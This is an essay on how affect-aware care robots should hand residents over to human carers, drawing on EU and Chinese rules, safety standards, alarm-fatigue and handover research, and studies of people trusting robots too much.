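Most of the triggers in the table are fixed rules, but the 5 percent threshold relies on a model's estimate of distress, which makes it much harder to test. An inspector can touch the front door 60 times in an afternoon, and if the robot calls every time, its true failure rate is probably below 5 percent. Showing the same for serious distress would take 60 real episodes, or about 30 weeks in a home with two a week. An update to the affect model would then make the result out of date.

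Passing the test at the door shows that the robot follows the rule, but not that touching the door is a good sign of danger, since some residents may touch it to check that it is locked. A fixed rule also treats everyone alike. A learned threshold could in principle account for one man who always paces before bed and another who paces only when he is in pain, but it would need many nights of labelled data from each.

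A home can get some of this fit without learning if it keeps the form of the rule and lets staff set the values. The hours might start at 11 p.m. for the baker and at 1 a.m. for a man who watches late films. A carer who knows the resident can explain why she chose the value, and the home can record who changed it and when.

If a developer does add a learned threshold, it should only be able to add calls, not cancel them. Suppose fixed rules catch 80 percent of dangerous episodes and the learned threshold catches 70 percent of the rest, for a total of 94 percent. If the learned threshold could also cancel calls, and wrongly cancelled one in ten of the necessary calls that the rules had started, the total would fall to 86 percent. The drawback of only adding calls is more false alarms, which the home can limit by raising the learned threshold while leaving the fixed rules alone.

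### A robot that steps in between two people

Rule-based designs for care are older than the current humanoids. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (2017), Shim and Arkin described one for people with Parkinson's disease, whose reduced facial expression can make a carer think they are cold or indifferent. The robot sits with the patient and the carer and is meant to protect the dignity of both.

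Arkin had earlier proposed an "ethical governor" for armed military robots, a piece of software that checks each planned action against a set of rules and blocks those that break them. The intervening version applies rules to the people in the room as well. It works roughly like this:

1. The robot turns its sensor data into facts that a rule can use, such as how loudly someone is speaking.
2. It compares these facts with stored rules, each of which is an obligation or a prohibition.
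3. If somebody appears to be breaking a rule, the robot selects a response, such as a remark or a gesture, and carries it out.

For example, a rule might prohibit shouting at the patient. If the carer's voice stays above a set volume for three seconds, the robot suggests a short break. Anyone who objects can look up the rule that triggered the suggestion and dispute it. That would be much harder with a neural network that had learned when to interrupt from thousands of recordings.

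The rule can still be wrong because it relies on how loudly a carer speaks. A carer may speak loudly because the patient is hard of hearing, and a robot that interrupts her would embarrass them both. A carer can also humiliate a patient in a quiet voice, which the rule would miss. Because the rule is fixed, such mistakes are predictable and staff can correct them, for instance by raising the volume limit for a patient who is hard of hearing.

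The governor has no receiver in the sense used here, because the robot itself decides whether to step in. That seems acceptable for a single mild remark. If the shouting continued, a care home would need a further entry that refers the quarrel to another member of staff, because a robot has little standing to settle it.

### What safety standards cover

The main international safety standard for care robots is ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2014. It covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more widely. In 2025 a working group was still drafting another standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to keep their balance, including walking humanoids. Its scope is industrial, so even the finished version would not be written for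 care settings.

ISO 13482 covers hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions and actions, and it covers stress as well as collisions. If a robot misreads a resident, moves towards her and makes her fall, the standard gives an assessor good grounds to object. But it sets no limit on how often a robot may mistake fear for calm, and it includes no test for whether the robot should have called someone.

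Engineers write machine safety standards mainly to prevent harm that the machine causes. But a robot can also fail to fetch help, as when it labels a man in pain as calm and rolls past his door. A certificate for physical safety therefore provides very little information about the deference boundary, and a care home should ask the manufacturer for separate evidence about cases where the robot should have called someone but didn't.

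Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that most of them also concentrated on physical safety, with less on standards and on social and ethical questions. The review also found that key safety standards had not kept pace with the technology.

According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) opened a draft guideline for comment on 25 August. It calls for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, including ways to grade what the robots can do, ethical requirements and assessments of their social impact. A grading method could be useful if it covered calling for help as well as walking and lifting, but the guideline is a plan for writing standards and contains no such test.

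### Human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include faces and voices. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue. They also exclude detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile or raised voice, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

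A care robot's software falls under the definition if it estimates fear from a resident's face, but may not if it estimates pain from the same face. Triggers such as a bed sensor or a touch on a door handle are easier to test and involve no emotion recognition, which gives developers a legal reason to prefer them as well.

The Act lists emotion recognition among its high-risk uses, and Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

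- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system so that it comes to rest in a safe state.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A care home that made an agency worker the overseer on her first night, without showing her how to stop the robot, would have trouble meeting this requirement. For a walking robot, a safe state can't simply mean cutting the power.

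Most of Article 14 concerns overrides. It doesn't specify when a machine must call someone or how long it may wait for an answer. A robot with a stop button but no way to alert a carer when a resident walks out might therefore appear to comply. A regulator could still reject that design, because Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. But the text gives regulators little guidance on what that means for a night shift.

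These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including emotion recognition, and the later one is for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as many medical devices. The postponement doesn't affect the Act's separate requirement that organisations tell people when an emotion-recognition system is being used on them, because that duty is outside the high-risk chapter.

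### Reading residents and staff in one room

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A care home is both a workplace and a home, and a robot's camera captures everyone in front of it, including staff.

The position seems fairly clear for residents, because they don't work there and the robot is usually detecting their distress for medical or safety reasons. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission distinguished between employees and customers in a similar way. For example, it considered that a shop or bank could use cameras to spot suspicious customers if the system did not track employees and had sufficient safeguards. The guidelines are not binding, and a court could read the words about workplaces more broadly.

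Now suppose a carer is helping the resident to wash, and the robot returns "resident: fear, 0.6" and "carer: anger, 0.7". The home has inferred a worker's emotion at her place of work. It would be taking a considerable legal risk if it relied on the safety exception on the grounds that an angry carer could hurt somebody. The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly, and continuously scoring every carer's mood in case one loses her temper looks much more like general monitoring than a specific safety measure. Fines for prohibited practices can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

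In Kuzmenko and Shvai's simulation, a robot that received a person's mood as a number obeyed fewer dangerous orders with harmful results. The same feature may be illegal in an EU care home if the person giving the orders is a carer and the number comes from her face. The rule against shouting is easier to apply legally. A robot that suggests a break whenever a carer's voice exceeds a set volume has detected a raised voice, which the recitals allow, but if it first concludes that the carer is angry, it has inferred an emotion.

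The safest design would not run the affect model on staff. The robot could recognise them by a badge that sends out a signal, and leave their faces and voices out of the analysis. Badges are better than face recognition, which would collect more biometric data from the people the ban protects. But badges will sometimes fail. If a carer lends a cold resident her cardigan with the badge still pinned to it, the robot would stop reading the resident's emotions, so the fixed triggers have to keep working whoever wears the badge.

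Even if the robot doesn't read carers' faces, a manager can still learn something about them from residents' logs. If a resident's estimated fear rises whenever one particular carer comes in, that pattern could expose mistreatment, but it could also wrongly discredit the person who always changes the painful dressing. The home should decide beforehand who may look at such patterns, and should treat them as a reason to ask questions, never as a finding against someone.

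The same issues arise in a private house when a paid carer visits, because she is at work there even though the resident and family are at home.

### China's rule about self-harm

China has come closest to writing a deference boundary into law. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for human-like AI services on 27 December 2025. It then issued the final measures with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026, and they have been in force since 15 July. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* contains an unofficial translation of the draft, and Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* one of the final text. The parts that matter most for care changed as follows:

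| Situation | Draft | In force since 15 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The user shows extreme emotions | The provider takes the measures needed to intervene | The provider promptly generates soothing content and encourages the user to seek help |
| The user clearly states an intention to commit suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes, for example with assistance, and promptly contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
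| The user is elderly | The user must register an emergency contact; the service may not simulate the user's relatives | The provider gives guidance and safety warnings and responds promptly to requests for help; the ban on simulated relatives is gone |

The final text therefore kept the call to a contact and dropped the requirement that a human take over. A provider may still have a person take over, since Article 13 leaves the form of intervention open. Geopolitechs sees the change as pragmatic. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, also describes the duty as intervention plus prompt contact.

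Article 13 requires the machine to soothe a user who expresses only strong emotion, and requires a human to step in when the user clearly states an intent. Such a statement is much easier to detect than despair in a face, but the rule leaves out residents who can no longer put their intent into words. A quiet man who has stopped eating may never trigger the duty to involve a human.

It is unclear how the measures would apply to a woman at the front door who says she is late for work. She has stated no wish to harm herself, so soothing her might be enough. Article 13 also covers other extreme circumstances that threaten life and health, which could include walking into the snow in a nightdress, though the translated text may require the user to express this too. The measures set no time limit for "promptly", so a provider that took ten minutes could try to defend the delay.

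The choice of whom to contact is also awkward for a care home. The measures name a guardian or emergency contact, who will often be a relative in another city and may be asleep, and do not mention the carer on site. The translated articles do not seem to prevent a home from registering its own night telephone as the emergency contact. That would get help to the resident faster, but the family would hear nothing unless the home told them.

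Whether the measures cover a care robot depends on what it does. They apply to services offered to the public in China that simulate human personality and communication to provide continuous emotional interaction through text, images, audio, video "and the like". Their definition does not mention robots. Wukong, the small robot that comforts residents in Shenzhen, could plausibly fall under it, while a robot that folds clothes would not. Latham & Watkins think the measures probably do not cover services for internal use. A care home might claim that its robot is for internal use, but the argument would be weak if residents were paying for the robot's companionship.

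Hong Yanqing, a Chinese legal scholar who helps to write technical standards, proposed three criteria in response to the earlier draft that would have made it clearer whether a care robot's conversations count as "emotional interaction". *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes the criteria: emotion recognition is active, its results affect what the system produces, and the system responds in a structured, empathetic style. A conversation that met any two would count. An affect-aware robot that talks to residents normally meets the first two, so its conversations would count even if its style were not empathetic. These criteria are one expert's suggestion and have no legal force.

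Companies may also respond to such rules by removing features. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, China's two largest AI platforms shut down their customised personas on the day the measures took effect. A robot maker could likewise decide it is simpler to switch off comforting conversation than to build a reliable way of reaching a human, which would leave residents with neither.

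### The objection to a sudden takeover

Singer and Sheehan report that the legal scholar Jeremy Daum objected to the requirement that a human take over, because a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse. They call the requirement "striking and logistically complicated", since a provider with millions of users would need trained people ready at all hours.

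Daum was discussing chatbots. A robot adds another difficulty, because a remote operator can start speaking through the familiar machine in the middle of a sentence. A resident who notices the change may conclude that somebody had been listening all along, and she may well be right.

The objection applies more to the suddenness of the handover than to the involvement of a human. A robot can tell a resident on her first day that it will fetch a person if she talks about dying. If she does, it can tell her that it is worried and is asking the night carer to come, and it can stay with her until the carer knocks. The operator can introduce herself by name before asking anything. Some people will still feel betrayed, and a few may say less to the robot afterwards, so it might miss the next crisis. But leaving a suicidal person alone with a machine seems much worse.

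Final measures such as phoning a daughter also break the user's confidence, and the call may reach someone who is frightened, untrained or part of the reason for the crisis. Asking residents in advance whom they would want to hear from would help with both problems.

### The proposed switch for emotional mode

China's newest initiative deals directly with humanoids. On 2 December 2026, MIIT announced a proposal for a mandatory national standard on their ethical design. The proposal is at an earlier stage than the "draft rules" described in the Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026). According to Xinhua's Chinese report, MIIT invited comments from 3 to 9 December on the project to write the standard and on eight other standards projects, covering subjects such as electrical and mechanical safety. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *China prepara límites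 al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) gives the drafting period as 18 months. No manufacturer has to comply with any of it yet.

As Xinhua describes the plan, the standard would require robots to keep reminding people that they are robots while they are on. It would limit "excessive" emotional companionship and forbid robots to induce emotional dependence. Users would have to actively confirm intimate physical contact, and they could turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch. The plan also includes automatic protection in private settings, encrypted storage of biometric data and an unalterable code on each robot.

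If drafting began at once and took the full 18 months, the standard would be ready in mid-2028. Global Times reports that an MIIT official expects Chinese output to exceed 100,000 humanoids in 2026. At that rate, factories would make about 150,000 more before the standard was finished. ABC Color reports that UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are among the companies helping to draft it. These companies know what is technically possible, but they also have an interest in keeping the requirements light. Clubic's *La Chine veut un bouton pour couper le mode affectif des robots* reports that UBTech's own U1, which has silicone skin and an emotional AI engine, is aimed at single people, and that the company promises them unconditional love.

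That product helps to explain why the plan concentrates on attachment. Care homes would use the same switch for different reasons, and its effect there would depend on what "emotional mode" covers, which the published descriptions don't define. If it covers only the robot's warm manner, a resident who finds the compliments tiresome could turn them off, and the robot would still detect her distress and call someone. If it also covers the software that estimates affect, turning it off would remove the robot's distress trigger, perhaps without anyone realising, while the robot still looked attentive.

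The standard should separate the robot's friendly behaviour from its emotion reading, perhaps with a control to turn off each and a plain explanation of what the resident would lose. She should be free to turn off both. The fixed triggers would still work, because a bed sensor and a door handle need no emotional mode, and the log should record the change so that the night carer knows to look in more often. The home would also have to decide who counts as the user, because if staff may press the switch on a resident's behalf, an overworked carer could press it to stop the calls.

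The rule on touch raises a similar question. A robot can easily ask before embracing someone, and asking before washing someone is ordinary good care. But a resident with dementia may confirm whatever the robot proposes, and a resident who is falling has no time to confirm. The standard would have to define "intimate" narrowly enough to let a robot steady a falling resident without asking, or include an exception for touch she had agreed to beforehand.

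Automatic protection in private settings could also conflict with safety. If it means turning off the cameras in the bathroom, the robot can't use them to detect a fall there. A floor sensor or pull cord could trigger the call for help without images. The drafters could require such a substitute wherever the standard makes a robot turn off its cameras.

China's science ministry published separate guidelines for research on intelligent robots on 30 November. According to Clubic, the ministry asks designers of robots for children, older people and disabled people to prevent excessive dependence and emotional manipulation. A care robot could meet that request and still leave a resident alone at an open door.

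## How handovers fail in care

Even if a home specifies its robot carefully, a resident can still come to harm at the front door. The robot may not call the carer, or it may have called so often that she no longer hurries. She may arrive late, or without knowing what has happened. The change from robot to human may frighten the resident. The carer may trust the robot over what she sees herself, and the home may blame her when that goes wrong.

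Most of the evidence on these failures comes from other machines and other kinds of work:

| What goes wrong | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| The robot doesn't call | Laboratory tests of emotion reading; a robot seal in a Japanese care home; falls among people over 90 |
| It calls too often | Intensive care; alarms in older people's homes |
| The human takes over late and unprepared | An airliner crash |
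| The call lacks context | Shift changes between doctors |
| Nobody answers | Hospital alarms; the design of home alarm services |
| The handover upsets the resident | Falls alarms on a hospital ward; phone calls from relatives |
| The human follows the robot | An online experiment with videos of a robot |
| The human takes the blame | A nuclear accident, an airliner crash and a self-driving car |

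Researchers working with an affect-aware robot have observed only part of the failure in the top row. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory experiment, a robot adapted its apologies to imperfect descriptions of people's feelings, but nobody's safety depended on them. The other failures are inferences when applied to affect-aware robots in care.

### The call that never comes

A handover can fail because the robot misreads a resident, for example by mistaking pain for calm. It can also fail when the robot reads a resident correctly but soothes her before a nurse hears about her distress. Suppose a woman with an undiagnosed urinary infection becomes restless at night, and the home lets the robot try reassurance before it calls a nurse. The robot asks about her garden, she settles, and its distress estimate drops below the threshold for calling. The same thing happens the next night. The robot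 has succeeded twice by its own measure, but the infection has gone untreated for two days because the robot relieved the symptom that might have prompted a nurse to look for the cause.

The anthropologist James Wright, who did fieldwork in a Japanese care home he calls Sakura, found that staff noticed subtle differences in how residents interacted, which can be early warnings of a health crisis. *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (Hundt, 2024), a review of Wright's book, retells the story of Ito, a resident with dementia who grew very attached to Paro, a robotic baby seal. She wanted to eat with it and take it to her room, and she spoke to people less often. Some staff thought Paro was good for her, but others worried that it was making her dementia worse by encouraging her to withdraw.

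Hundt suggests that Ito may instead have found the home overwhelming, and that Paro gave her both relief and an excuse to leave the room. He also criticises the book for paying too little attention to how residents saw things, so we can't tell from the story who was right. An affect classifier wouldn't have settled the question either, because even if it had correctly labelled Ito "calm", the staff would still have disagreed about whether that calm was good for her.

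When a robot fails to call for help, residents may not call for it themselves. *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, a study of people over 90, covers 141 falls in which the person was alone, couldn't get up and had some form of call alarm. In 113 of them, the person didn't use it. In care homes and similar institutions, the alarm went unused in 62 out of 66. A robot that waited for residents to ask for a person would probably miss many of these cases too, which is another reason for fixed triggers such as a fall.

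Calming a resident can hide the problem that upset them, so the robot should also tell staff when it has calmed someone. It could give the nurse a list each morning of everyone it had calmed, and call a carer during the night if a resident needed calming twice or had never needed it before. Reviewing ten names at two minutes each would take the nurse 20 minutes. The night calls would also sometimes bring a carer to a resident who was only sleeping badly.

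### Too many calls

*Alarm fatigue* happens when staff hear so many unimportant alarms that they respond more slowly or stop responding. Most of the research comes from intensive care. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* reports that monitors on 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco recorded more than 2.5 million alarms in one month, or roughly a thousand per bed per day. For the same project, nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014, *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*). The share of accurate alarms ranged from 3.3 percent for one kind of slow heartbeat to 68.7 percent for ventricular fibrillation, which needs immediate treatment.

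Even an accurate alarm may not require action. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that less than 23 percent of intensive-care alarms require intervention.

The review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which 93 percent of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Training seems to help only a little. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses responded effectively to 38.9 percent of alarms before they received a manual on managing alarms and to 46.9 percent afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm and then dealing with the cause or telling a doctor.

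A care home at night has far fewer alarms than an intensive-care unit but also far fewer staff, so telecare is a closer model. Telecare uses sensors and emergency buttons in people's homes to alert a call centre or relative. Zoellick, Lech and colleagues (2025), in *Fall sensors, home emergency system, and social service for ≥ 75-year-olds*, gave people in and around Berlin motion sensors and a necklace that detected falls. Over 12 months, 147 participants set off 1,897 alarms. Only 22 of these, about one in 86, were emergencies in which the person needed help. Half of all the alarms were accidental, and most of the accidental ones came from automatic detection rather than someone pressing a button.

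*Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses* reports a better ratio at a Czech service, where 55.3 percent of 4,409 alarms were accidental and 16.6 percent required the monitoring centre to intervene.

Telecare can cope with such ratios because the people who answer the alarms have little else to do at that moment, and because the alarms are spread out. The whole Berlin group had about five a day. In the earlier care home example, the robots raised about 78 alarms in one night, which would take a lone carer nearly four hours to answer at three minutes per visit.

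A carer who gets many false alarms might help more residents if the robots were less sensitive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one robot calls her in 92 percent of serious episodes, but gives so many false alarms that she responds promptly to only 60 percent of its calls. Help then arrives promptly in 55 percent of the episodes. Another robot calls her in only 80 percent of them, but she responds promptly to 95 percent of its calls, so help arrives promptly in 76 percent. A developer who tested only how many episodes each robot detected would choose the wrong one. The better robot still has a serious drawback, because it doesn't call at all in one episode out of five.

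*Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, another review, lists personalised alarm settings among the measures in programmes that have reduced alarm fatigue. Care home staff would need time to set these for each resident and recheck them whenever the resident's health changed. It might also help to send some alerts as ringing calls and others as silent notes on the carer's phone, although she may not read a silent note for an hour.

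More alerts don't necessarily mean fewer accidents, even when staff accept them. *Enhancing Quality of Resident Care and Staff Efficiency Through Implementation of Sensors* cites a randomised trial in which hospital units with bed alarms had about as many falls as units without. In the paper's own study of long-term care, though, staff reported that a sensor system spared residents some intrusive checks at night. That benefit may justify using such a system, as long as nobody relies on it to prevent falls.

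### Robots that need looking after

A carer can't answer calls while she is busy with the robot. In an interview with Danely in *Relatives and Robots*, Wright describes seven months at Sakura, when the home introduced three robots: the humanoid Pepper, Paro, and Hug, which lifts people. Staff had to clean, store, maintain, update and move them. Before lifting a resident with Hug, they had to bring it to the resident. Hundt adds that Hug caused traffic jams because it was too large for some rooms and corridors.

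The care workers rejected Hug perhaps more than any of the other robots, even though more than 80 percent of them reported back pain. One said it moved people "like a piece of luggage", and many wanted to care for residents with their own hands. They weren't opposed to technology in general. The home used tablets for its records and later adopted robot vacuum cleaners, which did a job nobody wanted.

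These problems came from handling the machines, not from misread emotions, and Sakura was only one home. The Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* summarises a much larger study with more favourable results, which analysed about 860 Japanese nursing homes using a 2017 survey. Some prefectures subsidised care robots earlier or more generously than others, and the researchers used this variation to separate the robots' effect from other differences between homes. Homes that adopted robots had fewer problems keeping staff, and employed 28 percent more care workers and 39 percent more nurses.

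Extra work created by robots could explain why a home hired more people, but not why it also found staff easier to keep. So the survey is good evidence that care robots as a group don't drive staff away. It is weak evidence about humanoids because the robots it covered included bed sensors and wearable lifting aids, which may need much less attention than Hug or Pepper.

All the extra employees were on flexible, often part-time contracts. Staff on these contracts may know the residents less well and would then depend more on what a robot tells them at a handover.

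Before buying a robot, a care home can measure how much staff time the robot takes up. If three robots each need 20 minutes of charging, cleaning and fetching per shift, the staff lose an hour every shift. The home can pay somebody else to do this work or buy fewer robots, but either choice reduces the saving that made the robots attractive.

### A late call to someone out of touch

Suppose a robot has kept a restless resident company for 40 minutes, trying conversation, music and a walk to the kitchen. It calls the carer only when the resident starts banging on the front door. The carer arrives when the resident is already very distressed, without having seen what led up to it.

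The crash of Air France Flight 447 is a well-documented example of what can happen next. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors on its way from Rio de Janeiro to France. The autopilot could no longer work normally, so control passed to the pilots, without their usual automatic protections. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled because its wings no longer produced enough lift. The pilots could have recovered by pointing the nose down, and for more than a minute the plane was high enough for them to do so. It hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

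*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the crash to examine how people and automation share control. The two junior pilots had done most of their flying in aircraft that they mainly monitored. Elish cites research showing that pilots generally become less aware of their situation as automation increases, and that skills fade when a machine takes over the task. A single crash can't show how often this happens, and Elish notes that automation has made flying much safer overall. But the pilots had several minutes and still didn't understand what was wrong. So a deadline long enough for a carer to walk to the door may be too short for her to make sense of what she finds there.

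Before the crash, the stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as invalid. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. A care robot could easily have the same fault. If a resident falls with her face to the floor, the robot can no longer estimate her affect, and a badly designed alarm would stop just when she needed help. A missing reading should therefore never cancel a call. The drawback is that if a resident has only turned her back, some calls will continue until somebody checks on her.

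The pilots also moved their control sticks in opposite directions, one forward and one back, and neither knew what the other was doing. A carer at the door and a remote operator could give a robot conflicting commands in the same way. The robot should accept movement commands from only one of them at a time and announce who that is, while still letting anyone present stop it. This would add a second or two to each changeover.

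To keep the carer informed, the robot could send a silent message to her phone as soon as the resident gets up, and update it every few minutes. This would take some of her attention even on nights when nothing goes wrong. She also needs practice at handling serious episodes. If a home has two a week and the robot handles nine in ten of them alone, people handle about ten a year, and a carer who works half the nights would see about five. Staff could handle more episodes themselves from the start, but the robot would then save them less time.

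### A call without context

Hospitals have tested ways to improve handovers between people, including those at shift changes, when the doctor who is leaving tells the next one about each patient. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes the start of the night shift as particularly critical, because the night doctor looks after more patients, doesn't know most of them and has less supervision. An agency carer on her first night in a home is in much the same position.

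I-PASS is a checklist for handover conversations. Its letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back. According to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, medical errors fell by 23 percent and preventable harm to patients fell by 30 percent after nine training programmes for doctors in the United States and Canada introduced it. *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* reports that a large study of doctors' handovers started with 24 errors per 100 admissions. At that rate, a 23 percent fall would prevent between five and six errors per 100 admissions.

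The improvement can't be credited to the checklist alone, since the doctors also received training and an electronic tool. Better reports also don't always lead to measurably better results for patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, analysed 705 written handovers. Eight of nine elements had improved after 18 months, but the researchers found no significant change in readmissions or in complications such as urinary infections. These complications may be too rare for a study of this size to detect a modest improvement.

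*Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls keeping up compliance the most evident limitation of I-PASS, and cites a study in which a structured electronic form raised it from 73 to 96 percent. A robot would have no trouble filling in every heading every time. It would have more trouble knowing what matters. A report for the 3 a.m. case could look like this:

| Element | What the robot reports |
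|---|---|
| Illness severity | How urgent the situation is, from facts it can observe: "She is ten metres from the front door. No fall. She has not mentioned pain." |
| Patient summary | When she got up, what she has said, and how this differs from her usual nights |
| Action list | What it has tried, what happened, and what it needs the carer to do |
| Situation awareness | What it will do if things get worse, and what it can't see: "I have not seen her left side." |
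| Synthesis by receiver | The carer answers "Front door, I'm coming", and the robot confirms or corrects her |

The robot shouldn't give a diagnosis under "illness severity", because a wrong one could send the carer looking for the wrong problem. The handover should include what the robot has already tried. Otherwise, the carer may offer the resident tea when she has just thrown a cup of it on the floor.

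A full report of this kind might be 80 words long. At 200 words a minute, the carer would need 24 seconds to read it, which is most of a 30-second deadline. So the robot should send one line first and speak the rest into an earpiece while she walks. But the earpiece could distract her while she makes another resident safe, and others might overhear private details. Repeating the message back takes a few more seconds but can catch mistakes such as a wrong room number.

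Information can be lost each time another person passes it on. *A matter of participation?* describes a Swedish municipality where a home alarm goes to an operator at a private company, who has no medical training and passes the information on to care staff. If each retelling kept 80 percent of the important details, two would keep 64 percent. A remote operator who takes a robot's call and then phones the carer creates the same problem. The robot can reduce it by sending its original report to both the operator and the carer, though the carer then has two messages to handle.

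### Nobody answers

If nobody responds, the robot remains with the resident, and its behaviour can make things worse. Suppose it says "Please wait, someone is coming" every 20 seconds. After two minutes she has heard this six times and nobody has come. She raises her voice, so the robot's distress estimate goes up and its program makes it speak more often, which upsets her further.

The robot should avoid promising what it can't deliver. It could say once, "I've called Ana. She hasn't answered yet, so I'm trying Tom," and then let the resident choose whether to talk. If she becomes more agitated each time it speaks, it should stop talking and move back, staying close enough to see her. Hearing about the delay may worry her, but so may a silent machine in a dark hallway. A home can rehearse unanswered calls with a staff member playing the resident. This takes a few hours of staff time and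 would reveal obvious faults such as the loop, but it wouldn't reliably show how somebody with dementia would react.

The robot also needs someone else to call if the first person doesn't answer. *Informal Caregivers' Perceptions of Self-Efficacy and Subjective Well-Being When Using Telecare* describes two services for older people at home. One sent emergency notifications only to the family carer's phone, so the handover could fail if the phone was on silent. The other had a 24-hour call centre. If the centre couldn't reach the older person, it contacted the family carer or sent an ambulance, the fire brigade or the police.

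If three people each miss half their calls for unrelated reasons, all three will miss the same call about one time in eight. But the reasons are often related. A stomach bug can keep the whole night team busy, and a wireless failure can cut off every phone in the building. The robot should therefore check that each call has gone through and have another way to raise the alarm, such as a mobile connection or a wired bell.

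Calling people one after another, with 30 seconds each to accept, delays the third call by a minute. Calling all three together avoids that delay, but it disturbs two people unnecessarily whenever the carer would have answered. The front-door specification starts with the carer alone and alerts everyone if the resident goes outside. A fall probably justifies calling everyone at once too.

### A handover that upsets the resident

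Sometimes the call succeeds but frightens the person it was meant to help. *Nurses' experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care* reports interviews with 12 nurses on a ward that used alarms to prevent falls. The nurses said the noise disturbed the patient with the alarm and everyone else, and disrupted their sleep. A resident who stands up and sets off a shrill sound may also think she has done something wrong.

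Quieter attention can also be unwelcome. In *Dementia family carers' needs and wants for technological solutions*, carers said that frequent phone calls could strain their relationship with a person with dementia, who might feel patronised. Neither study involved robots or tested how residents react when a stranger's voice comes from a familiar machine. Daum's objections to sudden human takeovers of chatbot conversations still give reason to expect trouble.

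A sudden change in the robot's manner could also upset a resident. In the specification for the front door, the robot stops talking and backs away when the carer says "I have her". This gives the carer clear control, but the robot was asking the resident about her life a moment ago, and its withdrawal could seem cold to her. Before moving, the robot could say, "Ana is here now, so I'll wait by the window." This takes about three seconds, so the robot should skip it in an emergency.

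A silent alert on the carer's phone avoids the noise but hides the call from the resident. If a carer appears every time the resident gets up, she may conclude that the robot is informing on her. It would be better for the robot to mention the call in an ordinary tone, even though some residents will object.

The carer's response on arrival probably matters more than how the robot announces her. *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* recommends that alarms help patients do what they were trying to do rather than forcing them back to bed. If the woman at the door wants to walk, the carer could put a coat on her and walk with her for ten minutes. Leading her back to bed might, in theory, take two. On a busy night, the extra eight minutes come out of someone else's care, so the home needs enough staff to make the kinder response possible.

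### When people believe the robot

A person who takes over a decision from a robot may simply adopt the robot's view. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in *Who Should I Believe?*, an online study in which 176 people watched a video of Furhat, a robot with a humanlike head, acting as a family's health assistant. The robot told a fictional user that it was four o'clock and time for medication, but the user remembered the time as five. Participants imagined themselves as the user and said what they would do.

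Of the 176 participants, 113 would have taken the medication at four, as the robot suggested, 53 would have taken it at five, and 10 chose something else. The researchers varied how friendly the robot was and how much it explained, but neither made a significant difference to the decision.

The explanation did change whom participants blamed. When the robot only stated the time, half of them thought the user had made a mistake, such as misremembering. When it gave details from its records, including that the schedule had been changed from an iPad through the family's shared account, only 22 percent blamed the user and 35 percent thought someone else had changed it.

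Wang and colleagues see a tendency to trust the robot too much. The main result is weak evidence for this, because the video doesn't establish who was right, and a written schedule is often more reliable than memory. The participants also had no memory of their own to defend. Another result is more worrying. Of the 70 people who thought the most likely cause was a fault in the robot or a change by somebody else, 28 would still have followed the robot, despite suspecting that its information was wrong.

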